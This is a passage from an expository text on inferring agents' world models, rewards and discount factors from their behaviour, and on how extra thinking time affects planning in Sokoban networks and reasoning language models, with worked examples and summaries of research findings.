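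Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is lit, without seeing the lamp or its switch. A correct bet earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The experimenter wants to know the probability r that the lamp is lit when someone sets the switch to "up". The true value of r is 0.8, so the agent bets "lit" if it is told that the switch is up. If it is told that someone has also forced the lamp dark, it bets "dark".

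The experimenter now mixes the two situations. With probability m, she only sets the switch, and otherwise she also forces the lamp dark. She tells the agent the value of m. A bet on "lit" wins with probability mr and a bet on "dark" with probability 1 − mr, so the agent changes its bet where mr = ½. By trying different values of m, the experimenter finds that this happens at 0.625. She concludes that

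r = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

She repeats the procedure with the switch down. If the agent now changes its bet at m ≈ 0.83, the lamp is lit with probability 0.6 when the switch is down. She then knows from the agent's bets alone that the switch affects the lamp.

Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of causes. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment can choose well for them only if she understands how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any such change. The full result requires an agent that copes with interventions on every relevant variable, though they expect less adaptable agents to reveal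 part of the model.

The experimenter also has to know what the agent wants. If a correct bet on "lit" were worth 1.25 to the agent, it would change its bet at m ≈ 0.56, and she would wrongly conclude that r was 0.9. The theorem therefore applies to inferring beliefs from choices when the goal is known. Inferring the goal usually requires knowing the beliefs, and even then several rewards may explain the same choices.

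Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of sub-goals and choices between sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far its chance of success may fall below the best achievable. For example, δ is 0.1 if the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best achievable. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other.

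Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can go north first and succeed if at most k of its next ten pushes open the door, or go south first and succeed if more than k do. A robot that knows the door's probability of opening picks the likelier option. For k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so it goes south. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it goes north. The experimenter sees its first step change between k = 6 and k = 7 and can infer, without the robot ever pushing the door, that the door opens about seven times in ten.

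For a true transition probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error bound is about 0.07, and making the goals about four times as deep halves it. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. In experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption about competence. But no method can recover anything useful about the transition probabilities from an agent that is only good at goals it must reach with its next step, whatever that agent knows.

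The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and the requirement that the agent sees the whole state. For randomising agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between north and south would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on the either-or goals without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also proved that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

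In all three papers, an agent "contains" a model if someone could calculate the model from the agent's policy. By this definition, a huge table listing the right first step for every possible goal would also contain a model. The theorems do not show that the agent uses a model when it chooses, or that researchers could find one in its activations.

### When the agent does not adapt

All these tests require the agent to get information about the change. The experimenter can retrain it, tell it, or let it find out during the test, and this choice determines whether the test measures the training process or the trained agent. If a robot changes its route after retraining, the training process has adapted, and the old policy may have been as rigid as the thermostat. A language model that changes its answer when a user mentions an ambulance has adapted without any change to its weights.

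A system can pass such a test without much intelligence. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a circuit that reverses its rule whenever switching on the heater makes the room colder. The thermostat now adapts to the cooler, so it qualifies as an agent, though it cannot plan. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test may also attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They think it is most appropriate for systems that behave like rational agents across many changes.

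Failing the test is harder to interpret, because the agent may have no goal or may not know about the change. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example to show how much depends on the agent's beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know they were the same man. An experimenter who used a causal graph with one variable for both men would misread his intention. Contingency degradation has a similar weakness, since an animal that has not noticed the free juice has no reason to stop pressing.

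An agent may also know about the change but have no reason to respond. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, heading right still gives the mouse a 55% chance of finding it, so a mouse that wants cheese should keep heading right. The experimenter needs a change that makes a different action clearly better.

An experimenter can separate ignorance from indifference by testing the same knowledge with a different response. Suppose the cheese has moved to the left square and the mouse still heads right. The experimenter gives it two levers, each of which delivers whatever is on one of the squares. If the mouse presses the lever for the left square, it knows where the cheese is and wants it, and its turn to the right is probably a habit. If it presses the levers at random, she still cannot tell whether it doesn't know where the cheese is or isn't hungry, and would have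 to try again with a food she has seen it work for.

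## How many changed environments it takes to recover a goal and a horizon

Suppose the mouse presses the lever for the left square. It wants the cheese, but the experimenter doesn't know how strongly, or how long it would wait. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring such quantities from behaviour. It starts with a policy and looks for the reward behind it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy given a reward.

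A single environment isn't enough to determine an agent's goal and horizon, even if the experimenter knows its policy exactly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. The first is in the scale and offset of the rewards, since doubling every reward, or adding 3 to all of them, leaves a perfect maximiser's choices the same in every environment. The second depends on the environment used in the experiment. If a robot takes the shortest path to a key and passes a coin on the way, we can't tell whether it values the coin. Moving a wall so that the shortest path no longer passes the coin could settle this.

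### One environment fits many rewards

Cao and colleagues work out how much of an *entropy-regularised* agent's goal can't be determined from its behaviour in a single environment. Such an agent gets a bonus for varying its choices, so at each step it collects f(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) instead of the reward f(s,a) alone. If λ is large, it acts almost at random, and as λ shrinks to zero, it comes closer to always taking the best action. Its action probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another, whereas a perfect maximiser's choices show only which action it likes best.

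Let Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′) be the value of taking action a and behaving optimally from then on. The agent's best policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ).

Taking logarithms, multiplying by λ and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s),

and therefore

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′).

The experimenter can measure π and T by watching for long enough, and Cao and colleagues assume that she knows λ and γ. She doesn't know V, but for any V she picks, the formula gives a reward for which Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s). Because the probabilities in each state add up to one, her V is the true value function for that reward, and the observed policy is optimal. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones, so n numbers remain free, one for each state.

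For example, a robot lives in two rooms joined by a door. At each step it tries either to stay or to cross. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose it chooses each action half the time in both rooms. Perhaps it cares about nothing. But it would behave in the same way with these rewards:

| | Try to stay | Try to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right room | 0.5 | 1 |

Being in the right room is worth 1 more to this robot than being in the left. Crossing from the left loses 0.5 now and gains 0.5 × 1 later, so it is as good as staying. In the right room, staying earns 0.5 now and 0.5 later, which equals the 1 the robot would get for leaving.

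An experimenter can set V to a constant instead of choosing a value for each state. The reward for each action is then λ log π(a|s) plus a constant, so the actions the agent is more likely to take seem more rewarding to it. Setting V this way amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly make this assumption.

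### What a second environment adds

Now the experimenter locks the door, so that both actions leave the robot where it is. The robot with no preferences still chooses each action half the time. In the left room, the other robot now chooses to stay in the corner with probability 0.62 at each step, because trying to cross still carries a penalty of 0.5 and no longer moves it. In the right room, it tries to cross with probability 0.62.

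With the door locked, both actions lead to the same future, so the experimenter can use these probabilities to work out the difference in immediate reward, which is 0.5 in each room. She then returns to the environment with the door open. For the robot to be indifferent there, the difference in future value must offset the 0.5 difference in immediate reward, so 0.5 × (V(right) − V(left)) = 0.5, and the value of the right room must be 1 higher than that of the left. She now knows all the rewards, except for a constant that could be added to every one of them.

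Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general if they are *value-distinguishing*. Adding w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)w(s′) to the reward, for any function w, does not change behaviour in the first environment. The same formula, with the second environment's transitions and discount factor, gives the changes that are undetectable there. The pair is value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change that is undetectable in both. The two environments may have the same transitions if their agents have different, known discount factors and this condition still holds.

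The result holds only if the agent pursues the same reward in both environments and has adapted fully to each. An experimenter who doesn't know λ can recover the reward only in units of λ.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) check the condition by combining the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. All 100 pairs of random environments they tried, each with 18 states and five actions, met this condition. So did a 100-cell grid in which the agent's moves went astray 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

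Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the door in the second environment jammed only once in a hundred attempts, the two policies would be almost the same, and a small error in measuring them could produce a large error in the estimated reward. An experimenter should therefore make the second environment differ in ways that matter to the agent.

An observer can't recover some rewards, however she changes the environment. Suppose a robot likes sunshine. It can't affect the weather, so it makes the same choices however much sunshine is worth to it. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, the reward can't be identified from any number of environments, even if the variable behaves differently in each one.

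An experimenter may be able to predict an agent without fully identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues studied an agent in a grid where wind pushed it around. They found that observing the agent under four wind patterns left its reward ambiguous, but any reward that fitted all four also gave the right policy under other wind patterns. The remaining ambiguity would matter if the agent could control the wind.

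Assumptions about the reward can replace additional environments. In the two-room example, if the experimenter knows that the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, the table of tolls and payments is impossible, and the robot's even choices with the door open already show that it values both rooms equally. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuated for reasons outside its control. Two environments were not enough to identify an arbitrary reward, but they were enough to identify the reward exactly when the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment.

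### Choosing which environments to try

Amin and Singh ask how many environments an experimenter needs if she can choose the transitions freely. Their agent always takes a best action, its reward depends only on its state, and she sees its choice in every state. For 100 states, she could proceed like this:

1. She pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. She then pairs up the winners, and after seven rounds she has the best state. A similar knockout among the losers finds the worst.
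2. She sets the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. In every other state, she offers the agent a choice between staying for good and a lottery that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If it takes the lottery at p = 0.5, the state is worth no more than 0.5, so she tries 0.25 next. Seven rounds narrow the value to an interval less than 0.01 wide.

She can test all the states at once, so about 21 environments are enough. In general, the number grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. She doesn't need to know γ, because the options she compares give their rewards at the same times. The method assumes that the agent values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes.

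Experimenters usually can't make a corridor lead anywhere they like, so Amin and Singh also tested mazes in which the experimenter could only add and remove walls. In a 10 × 10 grid, one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Every estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one cell. With 25 mazes, each chosen in turn to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, the largest error in any cell fell to 0.27. With 25 random mazes, it was 0.97 at best.

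In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose environments by a different rule. Their program keeps a range of plausible rewards and looks for the environment where the best compromise policy would fall furthest short of the ideal policies for each reward. It then watches an expert in that environment. This avoids wasting a demonstration on details that never affect what the expert should do.

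The rule was tested on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. An expert in a fixed maze always walked to the nearest goal, so further demonstrations gave no information about the other two. The program located all three goals and the lava strips after it had chosen three mazes and seen two demonstrations in each. Randomly chosen mazes gave worse results, and some had no route to any goal.

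Choosing environments deliberately helped less consistently in simulated control tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained new agents on the inferred rewards and scored them in unfamiliar environments, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100. In a continuous maze, chosen environments led to a score of 71, compared with 53 for random ones and 52 for a single one. For a simulated running animal, random environments did at least as well as chosen ones, with scores of 40 and 35, while a single environment led to a score of 16.

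### Telling a large reward from a patient agent

Apart from the lotteries, the methods so far have relied on a known discount factor. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent chooses a reward 4 steps away over one 11 steps away. The nearer reward must therefore be worth at least 21% (0.8⁷) of the farther one if the discount factor γ is 0.8, and at least 70% (0.95⁷) if γ is 0.95.

An experimenter who doesn't know γ can try to measure it together with the reward. *Horizon* here means discounting. An agent chooses between a near reward worth 1, which it gets at once, and a far reward worth R, which arrives k steps later. It is indifferent when

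Rγᵏ = 1.

The experimenter moves the far reward until the agent has no preference, which happens at k = 6. She still can't determine γ from this. The agent could have γ = 0.9 and R ≈ 1.9, or γ = 0.8 and R ≈ 3.8. Trying other values of k won't help, because with either pair of values, the agent would prefer the far reward at any shorter delay and the near one at any longer delay.

Next, she makes the far action fail half the time, with no second try. The agent is now indifferent when ½Rγᵏ = 1, and she finds that this happens at k = 2. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

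Rγ⁶ / (½Rγ²) = 2γ⁴ = 1,

so γ = 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84, and R = γ⁻⁶, or about 2.8. Four steps of waiting put the agent off as much as an even chance of getting nothing. The failure rate separates the two unknowns because it reduces the far reward by a known factor that doesn't depend on γ.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the second point of indifference were k = 3 instead of 2, γ would be 0.79 and R would be 4. If it were k = 1, γ would be 0.87 and R about 2.3. Repeating the test with other failure rates would help. For example, with a failure rate of 29%, an agent with γ = 0.84 and R = 2.8 should be indifferent at about k = 4.

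The calculation also assumes that the agent discounts exponentially, values a gamble at its average and knows the failure rate. Each of the following agents is indifferent at k = 6 when the far action is reliable and at k = 2 when it fails half the time:

| Agent | Discounting | R |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three assumptions | γ ≈ 0.84 | 2.8 |
| Believes the far action fails only a quarter of the time | γ ≈ 0.93 | 1.5 |
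| Treats an even chance as worth 0.4 of a sure reward | γ ≈ 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t/2) | Hyperbolic | 4.0 |

An agent that doesn't know about the failures would stay indifferent at k = 6, and the equations would then have no solution. The equations also wouldn't hold if the agent could try again after a failure. With γ = 0.84, R = 2.8 and a new attempt allowed at every step, failures would delay the agent only a little, and the point of indifference would move from k = 6 to about 5.

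The experimenter can detect hyperbolic discounting by postponing both rewards. If each arrives four steps later, an exponential discounter multiplies both values by γ⁴ and is still indifferent when the gap between the rewards is six steps. The hyperbolic agent in the table becomes more patient and is now indifferent at a gap of 18 steps.

The same effect can make a hyperbolic agent change its mind. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. The reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step later. With discount weights of 1, ½ and ⅓, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. When it is time to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. Someone who foresaw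 this wouldn't join, and someone who always stuck to the original plan would join and exercise. To infer the reward, an experimenter has to know which of these three kinds of agent she is watching and how it discounts.

Skalse and Abate prove that collecting more data in the same environment can't correct a mistake about discounting. Suppose an experimenter watches one agent and wants to predict what a second agent, with the same reward but a different kind of discounting, would do. If the two agents give different relative weight to the next step, then in nearly every environment that eventually ends, some other reward fits the first agent's behaviour perfectly but leads to a wrong prediction about the second.

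A limited search depth produces a different pattern. Suppose an agent doesn't discount but looks only six steps ahead, and R is 2.8. It takes the far reward at any delay up to six steps and never beyond. If the far action fails half the time, the far reward is still worth 1.4 on average, which is more than the near reward, so the agent's limit stays at six. If the limit stays the same across several known failure rates, the experimenter has evidence of a cutoff, provided the agent has noticed the failures.

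### When many agents share one reward

Several agents with the same reward but different discount factors can also supply the missing information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies such groups without assuming that the observer knows any of the discount factors. Each additional agent adds one unknown discount factor, but also a whole policy that the shared reward must fit.

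In a small test environment with two agents, every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried was compatible with some reward. About 40% of those rewards led to large errors in new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors were compatible with any reward, and the same was true in two other test environments. However, they had the agents' exact policies. One of their practical algorithms, for agents that always take a best action, ranked the three agents correctly from least to most patient but did not recover their discount factors.

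With limited data, the discount factor (γ) that best predicts an agent's behaviour may differ from the agent's own. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) simulated experts with γ = 0.99 in four kinds of grid world. They fitted a reward to part of each expert's behaviour at various discount factors, then checked which pair of reward and discount factor best matched the expert's choices elsewhere. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four, however much of the expert's behaviour they used. A lower γ guards against overfitting, as it does in planning with a poorly known model. An experimenter who chooses the γ that predicts best may therefore conclude that an agent is less patient than it is.

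### Goals and mistakes

More tests won't always distinguish the agents in the table of indifference points. One agent treats an even chance as worth 0.4 of a sure reward. If it values every chance q of success at q^1.32, its indifference points match those of the agent with γ = 0.84 and R = 2.8 at every failure rate. The experimenter then can't tell a cautious agent that strongly wants the far reward from a risk-neutral one that wants it less.

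Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat an agent's policy as the output of a *planner*, a procedure that turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. If she assumes nothing about the planner, she cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward there is some planner that would turn it into the policy she sees.

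A robot that always fetches the key may want it and plan well, or it may hate the key and always choose the action that is worst by its own preferences. Changing the environment doesn't distinguish these two cases, because both robots would find the new shortest route to the key equally reliably. The robot may also have no goal and follow a fixed rule that happens to lead to the key in every room.

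Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simplicity doesn't reliably rule out such explanations. It takes only two minus signs to turn a good planner into a perfectly bad one and a liking into a hatred. They prove that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest explanation of the behaviour. They also argue that a sensible account of a person is probably more complicated, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes. Observers therefore need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they can't get from behaviour alone.

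The argument about complexity is less secure than the proof. The shortest description of a person's behaviour may well use their actual wants and habits, which would make the absurd explanations slightly longer than the sensible one. But a preference for simplicity would then favour the sensible explanation only slightly.

Another reply is that the observer needs only modest assumptions. She could assume that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the robot that hates the key. Or she could study the agent's mistakes in tasks where she already knows its goal, then apply what she learns to other tasks. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness. Learning how the agent plans sometimes gave better estimates of its reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network used to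 learn this was an imprecise planner, which reduced accuracy more than the approach improved it.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. If she only wants to predict where the robot will go, she can use either explanation, since both give the same prediction in every room. If she wants to help the robot, she has to decide whether to bring it the key or hide the key.

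## Giving an agent more or less time before it acts

An agent that takes the nearer of two rewards may discount steeply, or it may have had to act before it worked out how to reach the farther one. Adding thinking steps before it acts helps tell these cases apart, because they give the agent more time to compute without changing its reward or discount factor. If it goes for the farther reward after five thinking steps and the nearer one after none, steep discounting alone can't explain its behavior. *Horizon* here loosely means search depth, or how many steps ahead the agent has computed by the time it acts.

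### A puzzle in which one push can be fatal

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these experiments are ten squares by ten, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer win, although the level may run for another hundred moves. A box can also block another box's only route. A player who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will sometimes earn a quick reward but make the level impossible to win.

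Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 of these levels, without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. The core of their main network is a stack of three layers with a memory. The network runs the whole stack three times on each picture before it moves. If i is the picture, z the internal state and f one run through the stack, then at step t

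zₜ = f(f(f(zₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

Each thinking step gives the network three more runs through the stack. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by what an agent does. They asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should not count as one because of how it works inside. In their view, a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time.

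### Waiting before the first move

Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level before acting. They used levels of medium difficulty, which a smaller network with no memory between moves had failed ten times. The pause raised the success rate by about 5%.

A simpler network with a memory, but without layers that mirror the grid, gained nothing from waiting, so having a memory isn't enough for a network to benefit from a pause. But the simpler networks also played much worse, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

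Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of network again. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the rate dropped slightly beyond sixteen. The levels that the network solved only after a pause tended to have longer solutions, which suggests that the pause does more than give the network time to process the board from a blank memory. If that were its only effect, it should help about as much with short puzzles as with long ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a level with a long solution may also be harder to process.

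When the network failed without thinking steps on levels that it solved with six, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one level, it began by nudging one box aside, then trapped a second while trying to deliver a third. After six thinking steps, it delivered the third box first, which left room for the others. The network had the same parameters both times, so its hasty first push didn't reflect a fixed preference for early rewards.

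Waiting sometimes hurt performance. In another level, the paused network delivered its boxes in a worse order and had to double back. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the network to larger boards, where it needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. The network probably had little training on motionless boards, so a decline after a long pause may result from distribution shift.

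### Pacing in circles

The network also delays without any prompting. Sometimes it walks in a loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles in medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Each move reduces the total reward by 0.1, and finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards for individual boxes, a loop of four moves increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

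If the network moves in cycles to gain time to compute, then giving it that time before its first move should make the cycles unnecessary. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves. The board didn't change during those steps, so the layout alone can't have triggered the cycles that disappeared. But they would also have disappeared if the network always cycled during its first few steps, whatever it was computing, because the thinking steps would have used up that period.

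Taufeeque and colleagues then let the network play until it was about to begin a cycle, and instead made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed, for at least 30 steps, the same path it had taken after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median length of a whole solution in the ordinary training levels. In those 60% or more of levels, the walking and the changing images made no visible difference. In the others, something besides time may have mattered, or a small difference in z may have changed which of two equally good routes the network chose.

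A network that merely fidgets could still pass this test, but a retraining experiment addresses that objection. Taufeeque and colleagues added a "do nothing" action (a *no-op*) and trained new networks with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 for each no-op, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. As the no-op penalty got smaller, the networks replaced more of their pacing with no-ops, and the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Every no-op still carried some penalty, so training should have removed delays that brought no benefit. The new networks are different agents from the one whose pacing prompted the experiment, and they solved between 60% and 70% of levels, depending on the no-op penalty.

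Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing purposeful, which fairly describes what training rewards, but the network may not represent a need for time. All the results above are also consistent with a network that keeps walking while it rates no push highly enough, and pushes a box once further computation has raised the rating of a push.

### Useful computation without search

An agent that does better with more time may not be comparing alternative plans. A pocket calculator can find the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gets 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Its answer improves with more time, but it considers no future actions and compares no alternatives. The Sokoban network could similarly form a plan without choosing between several, by starting with a rough route for each box and repairing conflicts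 one at a time.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network searches by comparing it with A*, a standard algorithm that explores the positions that seem to lie on the shortest solution. If the network searched in the same way, it should need more thinking steps in levels where A* has to examine more positions. They found no correlation between the two numbers and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the best. However, a search that explored positions in a different order from A* would also have produced no correlation.

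In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a network of the same design benefited from up to five extra steps. They thought complicated learned rules of thumb might explain such behaviour, and used internal probes to look for planning directly.

An agent that gains nothing from a pause may still plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without memory on the same puzzle, so it couldn't use a pause. A probe of its activations still predicted its box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, which suggests that it forms a long plan within a single step.

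Other agents plan but already have all the time they can use. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes an agent that tries out moves in a learned model of the game before each real move. Its imagined moves are visible, so we know it plans. In Sokoban, it did better with more imagined moves, until the allowance reached ten steps per real move. An experimenter who compared only ten and twenty steps would have seen no benefit from the extra steps and might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan.

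Whether planning helps also depends on the task. In the video game Q*bert, the same agent gained nothing from its imagined moves. Chung and colleagues point out that a player decides where to jump only once every five or more actions, so a five-action plan contains just one real decision.

The benefit of a pause can shrink as an agent gets better. The Sokoban network's gain from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. On medium levels, this gain later declined slowly, although the network continued to solve more of them. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network had learned when to pause on its own.

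### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires a pass through the network. A reasoning model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. Longer reasoning gives it more computation and more room to record intermediate results.

To find out what extra reasoning does, an experimenter has to impose it, because comparing long and short reasoning as they naturally occur is misleading. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each problem repeatedly until its reasoning fitted under a set limit. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They attribute this to the model's tendency to be brief when it is on the right track from the start, and to go on longer when it has made a mistake and has to backtrack.

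Muennighoff and colleagues extended a model's reasoning with *budget forcing*. Whenever the model was about to produce the marker that ends its reasoning, they suppressed the marker and usually added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the "Wait" it reread the word and found three. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its score rose from 15 correct answers to 17 (50% to 57%). The gain levelled off after six interventions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

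Budget forcing resembles a thinking step, but the added word is also a new observation. It hints that something may be wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues tested several versions in which they suppressed the marker twice:

| | Competition problems | Other mathematics problems | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| No added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
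| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Extra length alone did not help and may have hurt. "Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one competition problem, so the table is weak evidence about which word works best.

Later studies found that longer reasoning often makes answers worse. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three smaller models on mathematics problems. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a model's accuracy fell steadily as it was forced to extend its reasoning from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000.

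Training also affects the result. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared different ways of training the same model. One version performed well with up to six forced continuations but dipped at eight, while another got worse throughout.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that even the early gains may not reflect better reasoning. In their account, forcing makes a model's answers more varied, and this can raise its score by luck. Suppose answers lie on a line, scattered with standard deviation σ around a point that is a distance d from the best answer. If the score falls off around the best answer along a bell curve of width 1, the average score is

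exp(−d² / 2v) / √(2πv), where v = 1 + σ².

For d = 3, the average score rises from 0.030 at σ = 1 to 0.081 at σ = 2.8, then falls to 0.038 at σ = 10, although the model's answers stay centered on the same wrong point. In line with this, Ghosal and colleagues found that a model's answers became more varied after each added "Wait".

The account is less convincing for competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random scatter would rarely produce the right answer, so the account works only if the answers vary among a few plausible candidates. The raspberry example also looks like a real correction. But Ghosal and colleagues did find that, with the same 16,000 tokens, several independent attempts followed by a majority vote were up to 22% more accurate than one long attempt.

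In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report that a larger model's accuracy on 60 competition problems rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. They also counted how often extra reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the reverse. These counts can't be correct as described, because from 1,000 tokens onwards they include 142 corrections and 31 new errors, a net gain of 111 right answers on a test with only 60 problems. Their explanation that extra reasoning leads the model to abandon correct answers therefore rests mainly on the individual cases they read.

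### Cutting the reasoning short

An experimenter can also end the reasoning early and demand an answer, as the forced-response experiments did with people. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, this way on 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 74.2% when it had to answer after 1,000 tokens and 90.0% when it had to answer after 16,000. A heavily compressed version solved 41.4% when it had to answer after 1,000 tokens, but only 27.8% when it could reason for up to 32,000 and had to finish by itself, partly because it failed to stop. Forcing an answer separates problems that a model can't solve from those it leaves unanswered because it keeps reasoning.

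At the extreme, the experimenter forbids written reasoning altogether. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) did this in *The Depth Ceiling* to measure how far ahead models can plan without it. Their puzzle is a network of points with several branches of equal length leading out from a start. Suppose one branch runs from S through A and B to C, and another from S through D and E to F. The model sees the list of connections and has to name the first point on the way from S to F. A and D look equally good from S, so the model has to trace the whole branch to find that the answer is D. This example has a depth of three.

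OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached a depth of five without worked examples and seven with them. Reaching a depth here means doing detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so answers at that depth may still be unreliable. A tiny network trained from scratch reached three, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached five after training on the task. When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the steps, the models solved puzzles with a depth of twenty, the greatest anyone tried, after only 20 parameter updates.

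The maximum depth a model can handle also depends on how it learned the task. Models trained on puzzles of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but some trained only on depth five could handle depths of up to eight. These models could carry out a longer computation than they could learn from feedback only on whether their answers were right. At greater depths, models often found the correct branch but named a point farther along it instead of its first point, which the score counts as a failure.

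These depths measure how many connections a model can follow internally, but they don't show that it compares plans. A model that starts at F and works backwards has only one connection to follow at each step until it reaches the start. Xu and colleagues found signs that the tiny network worked backwards this way.

### When the world doesn't wait

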